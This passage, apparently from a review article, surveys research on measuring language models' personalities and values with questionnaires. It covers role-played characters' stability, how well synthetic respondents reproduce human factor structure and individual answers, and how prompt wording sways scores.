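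The anchored characters are coherent, but they aren't a sample of any human population, because the researchers chose one anchor for each value to spread them around the circle. The 300 rows also contain fewer than 300 distinct characters, since with 20 anchors and separate male and female versions of the questionnaire, a model at temperature zero receives only about 40 different prompts. Some of the coherence may come from the model matching its earlier answers, because the items shared a conversation.

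More recent work suggests that models can also fill in a profile from other kinds of information. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, models received the Big Five answers of 816 real people and answered nine other questionnaires in their place. The pattern of correlations between the questionnaires closely matched the human one (R² above 0.88).

### Whether characters keep their places when the topic changes

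In these studies, the questionnaire comes straight after the character description. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) put an unrelated conversation between the two. They had 21 models play 60 characters from Tolkien's Middle-earth and 50 famous people, such as Marilyn Monroe and Nelson Mandela. A second copy of the model played a human user, who opened by asking for a joke, a poem, a grammar check or an answer to a history question, or by making a chess move. After three messages, the user presented an item from Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire.

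The researchers measured two kinds of stability. Rank-order stability is the correlation between characters' scores on one value after two different conversations, averaged over values and pairs of topics. It is high if the characters who score highest on benevolence after a joke also score highest on it after a conversation about chess. Within-profile stability, which psychologists call ipsative stability, compares the order of a single respondent's ten values across conversations.

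A model can have one without the other, as in this invented example:

| Character | Benevolence after joke | Power after joke | Benevolence after chess | Power after chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frodo | 5.6 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Boromir | 5.2 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| Sauron | 4.8 | 2.9 | 5.3 | 2.0 |

Every character puts benevolence above power in both conversations, so the profiles are stable. But Frodo drops from first to last among the characters on benevolence, and the rank correlation between the two conversations is −0.5. The model's values stay consistent here, but it has largely stopped playing different characters.

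Rank-order stability was low in 2024. The best model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, reached 0.43 with the Tolkien characters and 0.50 with the famous people. The two versions of GPT-3.5 scored 0.20 and 0.15 with the Tolkien characters. For comparison, Kovač and colleagues cite human stability of 0.57 between ages 10 and 12, and 0.66 between ages 20 and 28.

They point out that this comparison favours the models. The people had years of growing up between the two tests, whereas the models had only a change of topic. The people were young enough for their values to be developing, while Gandalf and Queen Victoria are well-established figures. A model that scores below the human scores is therefore clearly less stable than people, but one that scores above them has not shown human-level stability. Schwartz retested Israeli students after two weeks, which is a closer comparison in time, and found correlations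 from 0.66 to 0.88.

Without an assigned character, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct had a within-profile stability of 0.84, higher than the human figures of 0.66 and 0.59 for the same age ranges. This result is closer to the hybrid stance because it concerns the default character under changing conditions.

The differences between characters became even less stable in longer conversations. As the number of messages rose from 3 to 43, Mixtral's rank-order stability with the Tolkien characters fell from 0.42 to about 0.16, while its within-profile stability stayed level. The characters drifted towards a shared set of values, much as in the invented example. Kovač and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning pulls them back towards the assistant persona.

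The characters' values were also only weakly related to what they did. When they could give a beggar up to ten coins, the more benevolent characters tended to give more, but the correlation stayed below 0.3 even in the most stable models.

Newer models do much better at keeping characters apart. The Flowers Team's *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, from the same research group, lists rank-order stabilities of 0.81 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.74 for Qwen3-32B, and 14 of its 31 models score above 0.66. But size and recency don't guarantee a good result, since Llama 4 Scout reaches only 0.50 and phi-4 only 0.10.

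These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2024 ones, because the Flowers Team changed the test. The new version uses a new set of 50 characters, gives each one a different topic, and includes much longer texts. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct scores only 0.28 on it, so it seems to be harder, and an easier test can't explain the improvement. The leaderboard's newest models date from the first half of 2025 and don't include the leading proprietary systems. None of them reaches the usual threshold for fitting the human structure of values.

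A model can also express a role-played character less strongly over time while its questionnaire scores stay stable. *Stable Personas* (2026) tested seven models with three prompt designs and measured both the characters' self-reports and how strongly their traits showed in conversation. The self-reports remained stable within and between conversations. But in long conversations, characters meant to show a trait strongly or moderately expressed it less and less.

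## Whether role-played respondents answer as people do

Researchers have a model answer in the role of many characters for two reasons. Some want to describe the model's range of characters and its steerability. Others use the characters as synthetic respondents in place of people, for example to try out a new questionnaire without paying anyone to answer it. Both groups produce the same kind of score table, but only the second needs the characters' scores to resemble those of real people.

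A model that played every sociable character as kind and every shy character as cold would be a poor substitute for people, in whom sociability and kindness are only weakly related. The pattern would still be a correct and useful description of the model, because anyone who asked it for a sociable character would probably get a kind one too.

A lack of resemblance to people does become a problem for describing the model when the researcher takes the meaning of the scores from human research. If the characters' answers to ten extraversion items don't rise and fall together, or do so only because the answers to all the test's items do, their total doesn't measure extraversion, even in the characters. The items may form other groups, which the researcher can still use to describe the characters but has to name and score afresh.

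### Comparing factor loadings

If a questionnaire measures the same construct in role-played characters as in people, its items should have similar loadings in both. A researcher can run the same factor analysis on both score tables, match up the factors, and compare each pair with Tucker's congruence coefficient:

φ = Σ(λᵢ × λ′ᵢ) / √(Σλᵢ² × Σλ′ᵢ²)

Here λᵢ is the loading of item i in people and λ′ᵢ is its loading in the characters. By convention, values from 0.85 to 0.94 indicate fair similarity, and values of 0.95 or more mean the factors are equivalent.

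If four items have loadings of 0.7, 0.6, −0.6 and 0.1 in people and 0.7, 0.6, −0.5 and 0.1 in the characters, φ is almost exactly 1. If the third item is reverse-keyed but the characters agree with it whenever they agree with the first two, its loading in the characters might be +0.5, which would lower φ to 0.48. φ measures how similar the patterns of loadings are, regardless of their overall size. Halving all the characters' loadings would therefore leave φ unchanged, although the factor would explain only a quarter as much of the variance in each item.

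In 2023, Sühr and colleagues compared loadings this way, judging the patterns by eye. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B answer the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire, as 100 characters with short descriptions such as "I am a vegan. I practice yoga daily." In people, the items form five clear blocks, one per trait. None of the models produced these blocks, whether the items came in separate conversations or all in one. Only GPT-4 partly separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items.

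This did not show up in alpha, which averaged at least 0.90 for GPT-4 and 0.85 for Llama 2, compared with 0.87 in people. A single dimension shared by all 60 items, such as how admirable a character is, would be enough to raise alpha on every scale. The high alphas that Serapio-García and colleagues found with their 1,250-profile design are therefore compatible with this result.

Sühr and colleagues also ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a structure specified in advance reproduces the correlations between items. On a fit index where 0.95 is acceptable, the five-factor structure scored at most 0.58 for the models' answers. But it scored only 0.71 for people's answers, which came from a different Big Five test, so failing to reach 0.95 doesn't distinguish models from people. The missing blocks are better evidence, although 100 characters is a small sample for analysing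 60 items.

In their later position paper, Sühr and colleagues illustrate the problem with one item, "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is meant to measure openness. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on the openness factor, so the factor explained 36 per cent (0.60²) of the variance in answers. In GPT-4's answers, the loading was 0.25, so the factor explained only about 6 per cent, and the item was about as strongly related to neuroticism (0.24) and conscientiousness (−0.21).

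These GPT-4 answers came from 100 repeated runs at temperature 1 with no assigned character, and the researchers had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 always gave the same answer. This is another reason not to treat repeated runs as people, but it provides little evidence about role-played characters. The 2023 experiment is more relevant to role-play.

Results also depend on the kind of character. Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 role-play characters based on 150 everyday descriptions from PersonaChat and on 1,000 demographic profiles of real people who had taken part in a BBC survey. With the everyday descriptions, alpha reached 0.70 on all 13 scales for GPT-4 and on 11 for GPT-3.5. With the demographic profiles, it reached 0.70 on only four scales for GPT-4 and three for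 GPT-3.5.

Age, income and marital status are only weakly related to how sociable someone is, so the demographic characters may have differed too little in personality. The more reliable set of characters still differed from people in that its Big Five traits correlated with one another much more strongly.

### Personality structure in 310 generated characters

The most encouraging structural result for written characters comes from *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (Mercer, Martin and Swatton, 2025), which repeated a study that began with adjectives instead of a finished questionnaire. In the original study, Ashton, Lee and Goldberg (2004) asked 310 people to rate how accurately 1,710 adjectives described them. Factor analysis of the ratings led to the HEXACO model of personality, which has six dimensions: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion,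 agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. The 2025 study used 310 characters played by GPT-4. GPT-4 also wrote their biographies, for occupations that the researchers matched to the census of England and Wales.

When Mercer and colleagues extracted six factors, three resembled honesty-humility, extraversion and agreeableness, and had alphas of at least 0.91. Factors resembling emotionality and conscientiousness appeared only when the researchers extracted seven. The researchers preferred a ten-factor solution because it had the highest average alpha (0.73). Eight of the ten factors resembled a HEXACO dimension or part of one, with emotionality split into separate factors for gendered traits, sentimentality and anxiety.

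Alpha may be a poor guide to the number of factors here. Several factors in the smaller solutions had negative alphas, which Mercer and colleagues attribute to badly grouped adjectives. But alpha also becomes low or negative if adjectives with negative loadings aren't reverse-scored. That could explain why a factor with strong loadings for both "messy" (0.60) and "overneat" (−0.67) had an alpha of only 0.45. The evidence for the human-like factors is therefore stronger than the evidence that the characters have ten dimensions instead of six.

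The same characters then took a 100-item HEXACO questionnaire. The absolute correlations between their scores and the matching adjective factors averaged 0.77, ranging from 0.45 for openness to 0.93 for conscientiousness. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet took the questionnaire as the same characters, its scores had an average correlation of 0.75 with GPT-4's adjective ratings. For the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the average was 0.22. More capable models seem to draw similar conclusions from a biography, so much of this structure may come from the biographies and from stereotypes the models share, rather than from anything particular to GPT-4.

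A less varied set of characters, with 83 occupations instead of 272, produced no honesty factor. Mercer and colleagues attribute this to the biographies. Each was supposed to include a negative fact, but GPT-4 chose mild ones, such as "bad time management". The main set of characters had a wider range of flaws, and dishonesty was often the first factor to emerge. The choice of characters therefore affects which dimensions appear, as well as how reliable the scores look.

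### Synthetic employees in Lithuania

A stricter test compares characters with the real people they are meant to represent. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, used a survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 items on work performance, work engagement and attitudes to change. They had 37 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, stand in for 100 of these employees. For each employee, the model received a profile of 11 facts, such as age, education and job role, and answered all 68 items in a single reply.

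For the engagement questionnaire, the average congruence with the human factors was 0.86, which would normally count as fair similarity. But when the researchers randomly reassigned the loadings to items, the average was still 0.76, and ten of the 37 models did no better than chance. This can happen partly because Tucker's coefficient is high for any two sets of mostly positive loadings. The result for work performance was much more convincing, with an average of 0.83 compared with 0.37 after shuffling. All 30 models for which the analysis found a solution did better than chance on that questionnaire.

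The models' answers also varied less within each employee's answer sheet, with a standard deviation of 0.79 points compared with 1.19 for real people. By a standard criterion, 67 per cent of pairs of subscales were too closely related to count as distinct in the models' answers, compared with 33 per cent in people's. Alpha was usually slightly higher for the models. Someone who tried out a new questionnaire on these characters might therefore overestimate its reliability and conclude that subscales which people distinguish measure the same thing.

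Response bias doesn't seem to be the main cause. In all 31 models that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė checked, answers to forward- and reverse-keyed items correlated negatively, as they should. Meyer and colleagues found positive correlations when they compared models at default settings and asked each item in a fresh conversation. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė showed each model all the items at once, which makes it easier to answer opposite statements consistently.

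The models' answers often differed between groups in the same direction as real people's answers. Real managers and other employees differed by 0.46 standard deviations on average across the subscales. Changing only the job role in a profile shifted the models' answers by 0.49 standard deviations, nearly always in the right direction.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė combined five measures of similarity into an overall score from 0 to 1. The measures covered the distribution of answers, correlations between items, reliability, group differences, and the indirect effect of attitudes on performance through engagement. The best model, MiniMax-M3, scored 0.81, while the real answers of the same 100 employees scored 0.89. A Gaussian copula fitted to the answers of the other 163 employees scored 0.82. This statistical procedure generates artificial answers with the same frequencies and correlations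 as a human sample, without using the meaning of the items.

The copula had an advantage because it learned from people's answers to the same questionnaire, and the language models had no access to those answers. It therefore can't be used for a new questionnaire that nobody has answered. But when a researcher already has human answers, the language model adds little on this measure.

A good overall score also doesn't guarantee that conclusions carry over to people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted an equation to each model's synthetic employees to predict work performance from attitudes and engagement, then tested it on real employees. An equation fitted to real people explained 28 per cent of the variance in performance (an R² of 0.28). The equations fitted to synthetic employees had an average R² of −0.14, which is worse than predicting the average performance for everyone. Four models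 matched the human result, but MiniMax-M3 had an R² of −0.24.

### Predicting a particular person's answers

A synthetic sample can have the right structure even if every individual in it is wrong. For example, shuffling the names on a perfect set of answer sheets would assign answers to the wrong people but leave the averages, distributions and factor loadings unchanged. Such mismatches don't affect an estimate of the population average, but they ruin a "digital twin" that is supposed to answer as a particular customer would.

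Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measure how well models predict individuals by dividing each answer into four parts:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

Suppose people rate jazz at 50 out of 100 on average, and one person gives it 80. The extra 30 points might consist of 5 from this person's habit of rating everything higher than others do (the person signal), 15 from a lasting fondness for jazz (the person-by-item signal), and 10 from a good mood that day (noise).

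Separating lasting preferences from noise requires asking the same people twice. A panel of 2,058 people answered 49 items twice, about four weeks apart. Of the variance around the item means, 6.4 per cent was person signal, 54.8 per cent was person-by-item signal and 38.8 per cent was noise. GPT-4.1-mini predicted each person's answers to these items from their other survey answers, which covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. It recovered about 10 per cent of the person-by-item signal. The person's own earlier answers recovered 58 per cent, and would have recovered more if they hadn't contained noise.

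This weakness is hard to see from an ordinary accuracy score alone. On a broader set of tasks from the same panel, the model scored 72.7 out of 100 for accuracy, lower than the 75.6 achieved by predicting the average answer of the other participants for everyone.

Longer descriptions helped only a little. In 18 further studies with people from the same pool, GPT-4.1 explained 0.10 per cent of the variance around the item means with an empty persona, 2.19 per cent with demographics and 4.44 per cent with the full survey record. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better. A simple regression on the same records explained 9.00 per cent, so the records contain useful information that GPT-4.1 did not use. However, the regression had an advantage because it was fitted to other participants' answers to the target questions.

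Training models on human answers made these predictions worse. In the 18 studies, training raised the spread of GPT-4.1's answers from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread, but the person-by-item signal the model recovered fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points of the variance. A sample can therefore become more realistic as a group while capturing less of how real individuals differ.

Lee and Wang (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, using the same panel of 2,058 people. They gave three models a real person's word-for-word answers to one questionnaire and had each model answer a different questionnaire as that person. They did this for 40 people and 139 combinations of questionnaires, then checked whether the answers to the two questionnaires were related in the same way as in the full panel.

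Across the 139 combinations, the simulated correlations tracked the human ones at 0.70 to 0.73, and 83 to 87 per cent had the right sign. Agreement between a simulated person's score and the real person's score was much weaker, averaging 0.15 to 0.21. The models were therefore much better at reproducing which traits go together than at predicting a particular person's scores. This is compatible with the results of Ahn and colleagues, who measured only the second ability.

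The simulated correlations were more accurate in direction than in size. In the largest group, 75 combinations of quite different questionnaires, the average error was between 0.19 and 0.30. The human correlations in this group had a standard deviation of 0.15, so predicting their average for every combination would have produced a smaller error. Some of the models' error is due to the small samples. With 40 simulated people, chance alone produces an average error of about 0.13 in a correlation near zero.

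The simulated correlations could also depend on which questionnaire came first. When Qwen 3.8 27B predicted people's conscientiousness from their empathy answers, the correlation was +0.63, but when it predicted empathy from conscientiousness answers, the correlation was −0.41. The correlation between two sets of real scores is the same in either order, so at least one of these results must be wrong.

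More information about a person did help in one of Lee and Wang's tests. When Llama 3.1 70B received a person's answers to 14 questionnaires and completed a fifteenth, the average agreement with the real person's score rose to 0.42. The highest figure, 0.82, was for a conscientiousness scale, but the 14 questionnaires included a Big Five test, which also measures conscientiousness. For ten of the 13 comparable scores, the best single questionnaire worked better than all 14 together, so the relevance of the information seems to matter more than its length.

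### Replacing the written persona with a trained variable

Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, get much closer to the human factor structure by replacing written descriptions of respondents with five numbers, one for each Big Five trait. They keep the model's original parameters fixed and train small additional modules to translate these numbers into answers. One module converts the numbers into eight artificial tokens placed before the questionnaire item. Others adjust the calculations in the model's last 12 layers. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the smaller of two models, the additions amount to about 0.4 per cent of the model's size.

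The modules learned from 15,775 people's answers to 30 items of a 50-item IPIP questionnaire. To create a synthetic population, Milano and Marocco drew new sets of five numbers with the same averages and correlations as the human data, then sampled an answer to each item from the model's probabilities. The table shows the average congruence with the human factors. Wherever a language model was involved, it was Qwen2.5 1.5B.

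| Source of answers | 20 other IPIP items | BFI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No trait information | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Written trait profile | 0.46 to 0.50 | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Trained variable | 0.84 to 0.86 | 0.79 to 0.80 |
| Trained variable, no language model | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| One half of the human sample compared with the other | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The BFI-2 is the better test, because the researchers had used the 20 IPIP items to choose the best version of the trained modules. A congruence of 0.80 is below the usual threshold for fair similarity, but well above the result for written profiles. Those profiles were tested on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, so the gap may be smaller for leading models, which are much better at following descriptions.

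Milano and Marocco also gave the synthetic respondents questionnaires on grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination. The training had not included any links between these attributes and the Big Five. For the Qwen model, the pattern of correlations matched published human research at 0.87 on average. A crude rule that all desirable traits correlate with one another reached 0.82, so only a small part of the match is evidence of more specific knowledge.

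Whether this method still measures the original model depends on the claim being made. When Milano and Marocco replaced the language model with a small network that received only a numerical summary of each item's text, most of the structure disappeared. The language model must therefore already contain information about how differently worded items relate to one another, which the additional modules use, so the result is a finding about the original model's capacity.

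The scores describe the model and the modules together. The modules learned from human data how people with particular traits answer, and the correlations between traits in the synthetic population also came from human data. A user who types a persona prompt into the original model won't get these respondents. They may be better substitutes for people, but their answers can't show which characters the original model plays or how well it follows a written description.

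## One model, the same test in many wordings

Under the hybrid stance, a researcher keeps the default character and varies the test. The researcher can change the instruction, the wording and order of the items, and the order and labels of the answer options. Each version of the prompt gives one score per trait. The result is the distribution of those scores, including its average, spread and any outliers.

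In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) argue for testing this way, though they don't describe it as a separate stance. Because small changes to a prompt can change a model's output considerably, they recommend checking whether a behaviour recurs across a battery of varied prompts with the answer options shuffled. New wordings also make it less likely that the model is reproducing a test from its training data. Hagendorff and colleagues doubt self-report measures in general, and advise reading such scores as facts about a model under one particular prompt. A researcher who wants to claim more has to show that the score holds across many prompts.

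The cheapest design changes one thing at a time. *CAPE* (2025), for example, has three variants each of the instruction, the items, the option wording, the option order and the temperature, and runs each variant three times. Combining every version of every component takes far more runs but can reveal trouble that occurs only in combination. Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, crossed five instructions, five versions of the items, ten languages, five kinds of option label and two option orders:

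5 × 5 × 10 × 5 × 2 = 2,500 versions

GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores formed one main cluster with 77 outliers. Nearly all the outliers came from prompts in Arabic or Chinese that numbered the options 1 to 5 and put strong agreement first. None of these features caused the outliers on its own.

### Two early studies with opposite conclusions

Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, took three prompts from earlier studies, reasoning that three groups of researchers had independently considered them fair ways to give a test. One lists the options from A to E, one numbers them from 1 to 5, and one lists no options and simply asks for a number between "agree" and "disagree". Gupta and colleagues also reversed the scale in each prompt, then gave all six versions of a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models.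 These are ChatGPT's average scores:

| Prompt | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 4.48 | 4.35 | 4.57 | 3.72 | 4.27 |
| Letters, reversed | 4.03 | 4.05 | 4.02 | 3.93 | 4.02 |
| Numbers | 3.32 | 3.30 | 3.22 | 3.08 | 3.20 |
| Numbers, reversed | 3.68 | 3.62 | 3.72 | 3.35 | 3.75 |
| No listed options | 2.57 | 2.53 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.52 |
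| No listed options, reversed | 3.60 | 3.53 | 3.60 | 3.22 | 3.55 |

ChatGPT's scores differed significantly in 29 of 30 comparisons between versions of the test, and the Llama models' scores in 19 to 26. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the tests are unreliable for language models, and cited earlier research in which reversing the options did not change people's personality scores.

Huang and colleagues concluded the opposite from their 2,500 versions of the 44-item Big Five Inventory, after comparing the spread of GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores with the spread among people. The table shows the standard deviations for both, and for the three other models they tested.

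| Respondents | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2,500 versions | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, 2,500 versions | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2,500 versions | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2,500 versions | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| People | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

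GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores varied about half as much between wordings as scores vary between people, and GPT-4 Turbo's varied about as much as people's do. Huang and colleagues also count GPT-4 Turbo as consistent because its scores cluster instead of spreading evenly over the possible range, but the comparison with people doesn't support this.

Sampling can't explain much of the disagreement between the studies, because Gupta and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.01 and Huang and colleagues ran theirs at zero. Huang and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Gupta and colleagues scored the most common of five or ten sampled answers instead of an average, but Gupta and colleagues mention that method only to explain why they didn't need it.

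The disagreement is partly about what counts as a large effect. Gupta and colleagues asked whether rewording shifts scores at all, while Huang and colleagues asked whether the shifts are large compared with differences between people. In Huang's data, reversing the options also produced statistically significant shifts in all five of GPT-3.5 Turbo's trait scores, but the shifts were only 0.04 to 0.16 points.

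That doesn't account for ChatGPT's openness falling from 4.48 to 2.57, but scoring may. Gupta and colleagues don't say whether they flipped the answers to reverse-keyed items. With one prompt, Llama 2 13B scored exactly 4 on all 60 neuroticism items. If they did flip the answers, the model must have agreed with every anxious statement and disagreed with every calm one. More likely, the model gave the same answer to everything and the researchers averaged the raw answers. In that case, the first table mostly shows how far each prompt pushes a model towards one end of the scale. Gupta and colleagues also asked about one statement at a time, while Huang and colleagues showed the model 17 to 27 at once, which makes it easier to answer opposite statements consistently.

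Huang also compares each version of the items with the average of the rest, which obscures some larger differences between individual versions. The published differences imply that the two versions furthest apart differed by about 0.44 points on extraversion, although they were supposed to mean the same thing.

Research on values and political opinions has also produced mixed results. According to Ye and colleagues, Moore and colleagues (2024) found that models answered value questions fairly consistently across paraphrases, translations and answer formats, but less so on controversial topics. Base models were more consistent than fine-tuned ones. Röttger and colleagues (2024) found that small changes in the prompt shifted models' answers to a political questionnaire, and that models answered differently when forced to pick an option than when free to write their own answers.

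Röttger's second finding matters for any hybrid study of questionnaires. Every prompt that Gupta and Huang used requires the model to choose from a scale. A model could give the same number under all 2,500 versions and still express a different view in an ordinary reply, and rewording the prompts within that format would not reveal the difference.

### Why a high alpha can be a bad sign

A table with one row per wording has enough rows to calculate Cronbach's alpha. Ye and colleagues interpret the result in the usual way and say that a high alpha across varied prompts shows that the test reliably captures the model's traits, whether the prompts change the character, the wording or both.

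This reading makes sense when the prompts change the character, because characters can have different levels of a trait. But if only the wording changes, every row comes from the same respondent with the same trait level. Item scores can then rise and fall together only if the wording shifts them together, so alpha measures an effect of wording that the tester hopes is absent.

Suppose a model's answer to item i under wording w is

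answer = aᵢ + s_w + noise

where aᵢ is the model's usual answer to the item and s_w is a shift that the wording causes in every item. The covariance between any two items is then the variance of s_w. If that variance is 0.25, and the noise in each item also has a variance of 0.25, the items correlate at 0.5. For ten items,

α = (10 × 0.5) / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.91

A second model with the same noise but no shared shift would have an alpha of about zero, yet its average over the ten items would be steadier. Averaging over items reduces noise but not a shared shift, so the second model's average has a standard deviation of √(0.25/10), or 0.16 points, compared with √(0.25 + 0.25/10), or 0.52 points, for the first.

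For ChatGPT's scores in Gupta's study, treating the five traits as items of a single scale and the six prompts as respondents gives an alpha of 0.99. All five averages are high with the lettered prompt and low with the one that lists no options, so the high alpha reflects the effect of the prompt and doesn't show that openness and neuroticism are the same attribute.

A balanced questionnaire protects against part of this problem. If five of the ten items in the example are reverse-keyed, the shifts towards "agree" cancel out in scoring, and alpha falls to about −1.1. Balancing doesn't help if a wording changes how the model presents itself. A breezy instruction might make the model agree more with "Am the life of the party" and less with "Don't talk a lot", which would raise alpha. The items would then measure a real difference in how extraverted the answers are, but one caused by the instruction.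 A high alpha on a balanced scale therefore suggests that some of the supposedly equivalent wordings act as weak persona prompts.

Huang and colleagues don't calculate alpha because, they argue, rewording alters the scale. They still describe GPT-3.5 Turbo's results as satisfactory internal consistency. They measured something closer to agreement between parallel forms, which the standard deviation of the trait scores describes more directly.

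### Question order, model size and reasoning

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, by Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), is the largest study of this kind. They collected over 2 million answers to the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item test of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They put the questions in 250 random orders and had a language model write 100 paraphrases of each question, which two of the researchers checked and improved. Most experiments ran at temperature zero, so sampling didn't add to the variation.

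Larger models gave more consistent answers, but even in models with over 400 billion parameters, answers to individual questions had standard deviations above 0.3 points. Tosato and colleagues call this persistent instability. Huang and colleagues had called GPT-3.5 Turbo consistent on the basis of a similar number, a spread of about 0.4 in its trait scores. Huang's number is arguably less reassuring, because each trait score is an average of eight to ten questions, and averaging can reduce the spread. A standard deviation of 0.3 per question would shrink to 0.1 in the average of nine questions if wording affected each question independently, but would stay at 0.3 if wording moved all the answers together.

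Some of the improvement with size may come from the limits of the scale. Larger models described themselves in more extreme and more flattering terms, and a model that already answers 5 has less room to vary.

Question order matters only when earlier questions and answers remain in the conversation. Compared with asking each question separately, keeping this history made answers to paraphrased questions much less consistent in 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters and more consistent in the four larger models. Huang and colleagues had found that item order had little effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, but they gave the model many items at once instead of one by one.

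Letting models reason before answering made their answers less consistent in most cases, including in comparisons of Claude models with reasoning on and off. These comparisons used a temperature of 0.6, so a model could write a different justification on each run and then answer to match. Most GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models became more certain of each number they gave even as the numbers varied more from run to run, so a model's confidence in a single answer is a poor guide to whether it will give that answer again.

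Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the architecture needed for consistent behaviour, but their data don't support so broad a conclusion. The tests of paraphrasing and conversation history included only four models with 50 billion parameters or more, and the leading proprietary models were tested only in the reasoning experiment. They also observed only questionnaire answers.

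Models look more consistent when the same prompt is repeated. *PTCBENCH* (2026) tested models five times under neutral conditions and found very little variation, which it interprets as a stable baseline personality. But repeating a prompt can't show how much the baseline depends on that prompt.

### Judging wording against a signal

A spread of half a point is hard to interpret without a comparison. Huang and colleagues compared the effect of wording with differences between people. *The Unsampled Truth*, by Schwager, Hau and colleagues, instead compares it with differences between characters played by the same model.

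They gave the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad to 13 open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered as five invented people from an existing dataset, such as Antonia Crockett, a 28-year-old who likes street photography, yoga and late-night coding. For each character, the model answered every item under the 625 prompts described earlier, which combine five versions each of the character description, the instruction, the item and the option symbols. They recorded the probability of each answer instead of a single choice.

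To compare the answers to two prompts, they used the 1-Wasserstein distance. The probabilities of the five answers can be pictured as five piles of sand. The distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where moving all the sand by one step counts as 1. If F(k) and G(k) are the probabilities of answering k or lower under the two prompts,

distance = |F(1) − G(1)| + |F(2) − G(2)| + |F(3) − G(3)| + |F(4) − G(4)|

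If the model always answers 4 under one prompt and always answers 3 under another, the distance is 1. If it is instead equally likely to answer 3 or 4 under the second prompt, the distance is 0.5. The measure also detects changes that don't affect the average. If the model always answers 3 under one prompt and is equally likely to answer 1 or 5 under another, the average is 3 in both cases, but the distance is 2.

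Changing only a prompt's wording and format, while keeping the same character and item, shifted answers on the Big Five Inventory's five-point scale. The average shift ranged from 0.50 points in Ministral 3 3B to 1.05 in Qwen3 0.6B. Larger models varied less in some families but not in others. The average shift fell from 1.05 points in the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.58 in the largest, but rose from 0.54 in the smaller Gemma 4 model to 0.64 in the larger.

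In nearly all the models, the instruction and the option symbols affected responses more than the wording of the item or the character description did. Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instruction, and Llama models to the symbols. A small shift doesn't always indicate robustness, since Llama 3.2 1B's responses hardly changed with some prompt components, apparently because the model failed to process them.

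Schwager and colleagues then divided the variation in each item's answers among the five components. Only the choice of character counts as signal, and the other four components count as artifacts of the prompt:

artifact share = variation explained by the four artifacts / (variation explained by the four artifacts + variation explained by the character)

In a made-up example, the character explains 20 per cent of the variation, the instruction 12, the symbols 8, the item wording 3 and the wording of the description 2. The last four add up to 25 of these 45 points, so the artifact share is 56 per cent. The calculation leaves out the remaining 55 per cent, which comes from combinations of components.

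For most models and most Big Five items, the artifact share was above 50 per cent, so the wording and format explained more than the character's identity did. The signal was stronger in larger models, but the artifact share for some items was still above 50 per cent at 14 billion parameters. On the Short Dark Triad, the median artifact share was between 80 and 100 per cent for most models.

These shares depend heavily on the choice of characters. Antonia's description is mostly about her hobbies and gives little indication of whether she manipulates people, so a model has little basis for scoring her differently from the other four on Machiavellianism. Five characters ranging from saintly to ruthless would have produced more signal, and so a lower artifact share, even if the model were just as sensitive to wording. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their characters may contain too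 little information about the traits. The formula also compares four sources of artifact with one source of signal, so varying another part of the prompt would tend to raise the artifact share.

The scoring method may matter too. Schwager and colleagues cite Hua and colleagues (2025), who argue that scoring by probabilities or exact matches exaggerates models' sensitivity to prompts. Most of the 13 models put 10 to 15 per cent of their probability on replies outside the five options, and the larger Ministral models put over 30 per cent there. But Qwen3 8B put almost none there and its answers still moved by 0.63 steps, so failure to follow the format can't be the whole explanation. This design has not been tested with full written replies, which might be steadier, or on larger or proprietary models.

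### An unstable model or an unsuitable test

If a single model's scores vary widely across wordings, a researcher can't tell from those scores alone whether the cause is the model, the questionnaire or the set of wordings. The researcher can give the same wordings to other models, and can also give the same model another questionnaire to see whether the variation is specific to the first one.

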